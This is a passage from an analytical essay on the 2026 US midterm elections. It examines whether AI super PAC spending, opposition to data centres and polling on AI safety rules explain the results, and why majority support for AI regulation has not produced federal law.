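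| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost | National swing |
| Texas, Ohio and Georgia, governor | Democrats promised to halt new data centres | Democrats won all three | National swing; electricity prices |

The national swing against Republicans appears in every row. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters in the AP survey as exhausted and exasperated by the president. Such a swing hurts Republicans whatever they think about AI and whichever side's money backs them. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost.

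For the same reason, the losses are weak evidence that voters punished the industry. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The side backed by cryptocurrency or AI money had lost nine. Supporters of the losing side in those races had spent $74.7 million, but more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in the Ohio Senate race, so the total shows very little about AI.

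Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) goes further and concludes that the lawmakers keenest on AI were the most likely to lose. Its scorecard rated members of Congress from sceptics to "boosters", and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were boosters. That proportion means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who won were also boosters. If 80% of House Republicans in competitive seats were boosters, we would expect about 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if their views on AI had no effect. The article also says that two of the five defeated Republican senators were boosters, but gives this as 60%. That figure is correct only if Graham is counted as a third, and the article classes Graham by donations instead of by score.

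Earlier polling on AI rules doesn't explain the results either. In January the AI Policy Institute surveyed ten toss-up House districts, and 81% of voters there preferred guardrails to no regulation. At least five of those districts later voted out Republicans whom Newsweek rated as boosters. But the institute found the same 81% in states with competitive Senate races, and 78% nationally in June. A preference about equally common everywhere can't explain why one candidate lost and another won.

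Data centres are a more plausible influence, because the parties did differ on them. In Newsweek's scorecard, Republican and Democratic lawmakers were close together on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centres. Democrats and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres. In Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where construction is concentrated, Democrats whose platforms included tough positions on data centres ended long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, reports that all three new governors promised moratoriums.

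But the advertisements rarely separated data centres from the cost of living. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption", with data centre builders getting tax breaks while voters paid higher bills. Barrett (2026), in *Voters elected governors to curb data centers*, also describes power bills as the issue that hurt the AI industry. Neither Newsweek nor White compared Democrats who campaigned on data centres with similar Democrats who did not, which would be necessary to isolate the issue's effect.

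### Local votes on data centres

Local referendums are better evidence because voters answered a question about data centres without also choosing a party. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a CNBC count of 41 such measures in ten states on 3 November. The side opposed to data centres won 40 of them. Lundry's figure of 46 out of 47 evidently covers a wider set.

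The measures tracked in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) include bans, limits on power capacity, zoning decisions about particular sites, agreements with developers, and nonbinding advisory questions. Winning nearly all of them therefore does not mean that nearly everyone wanted a ban.

This result doesn't require unusually strong opposition. In several national polls, about 70% of people with an opinion opposed a local data centre. If support for restrictions averaged 70% across towns, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, restrictions would win a majority in about 98% of towns, or 40 out of 41. So the result is what we would have predicted from the polls, if people voted as they had answered.

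The towns that voted, most of them in Ohio and Illinois, were not a random sample. Many measures reach the ballot because opponents organise or a developer has already proposed a project, and places that welcome data centres have little reason to hold a vote. This probably raised the success rate, though the polls suggest that restrictions would also have won in most other towns.

Reporters covering the votes mainly found local and financial motives. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) mentions utility costs and pollution.

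Unlike the freeze referendums, which could not stop the Soviet Union from building missiles, many of these votes could have a direct effect, because a town can refuse to rezone land for a data centre. That makes it much easier for local majorities on data centres to get what they want than for national majorities on AI safety.

### Why large majorities have not produced federal rules

On 29 September 2026, Trump had lunch at the White House with technology executives and announced that AI companies would police themselves on safety. Claims Journal reports that the executives agreed to third-party assessments of their models and stricter internal controls, all voluntary, in place of new federal rules. The next day, Quinnipiac published a poll in which 86% of Americans favoured requiring companies to meet independent standards, 91% thought it important for the country to have AI guardrails,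 and 81% put safety ahead of innovation.

The interviews ended two days before the lunch, so the poll does not show what people thought of the agreement. Some respondents may have been satisfied with outside assessments even if the law did not require them. But in a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, likely voters preferred required review to voluntary review by about three to one. As Mousicos noted, Congress had still not passed a federal AI law by the end of October.

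Low salience is the simplest explanation. A member of Congress who votes against safety testing will disappoint most constituents but may lose few of their votes, because they choose candidates based on the economy or democracy. The nearly even split in trust between the parties also contributes, because a voter who believes that neither party can handle AI has no obvious party to reward.

Strength of feeling also matters, and the headline percentages don't show it. Only about half of those who supported a pause in Verasight's 2025 survey did so strongly. The rules could be worth billions of dollars to the companies on the other side, whose executives can put their case to the president in person.

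Organised spending explains less than its size suggests. AI super PACs spent $79 million, most of it before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Some of that money funded pro-safeguards campaigns, and Leading the Future spent much of its general-election money on safe seats. White describes a strategy such groups use, giving modest sums to near-certain winners to gain goodwill and look successful. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

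But election results might not show the main effect of the money. A legislator who saw Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor a safety bill.

President Trump is another obstacle. He opposes slowing AI down, and Congress can override his veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Even with their new majorities, Democrats could not easily require safety tests against his wishes.

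Supporters of regulation can reply that voters sometimes come to care about an issue quickly. Between June and July 2026, the share of likely voters in Emerson's polls who named threats to democracy as their top issue rose from 18% to 28%, while the share naming the economy fell by 11 points. Opposition to local data centres also grew quickly, and by the autumn the subject was widespread in campaign advertising. A serious AI accident could make voters care more about safety testing, and the majority that already supported it would then matter much more.

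But the public does not always hear about alarming events. Most people in the August focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face attack. Salience can also fall before Congress acts, as it did for the nuclear freeze between 1982 and 1984.

Politicians may also respond to an issue without doing what safety campaigners want. Before the election, Congressional Republicans tried to calm anger about data centres with the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have kept the cost of grid upgrades off household bills. The bill, which did not deal with testing AI models, failed, and Husted, its Senate sponsor, lost his seat. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) expect the new Democratic governors to slow construction, a promise they could keep without requiring any safety tests.
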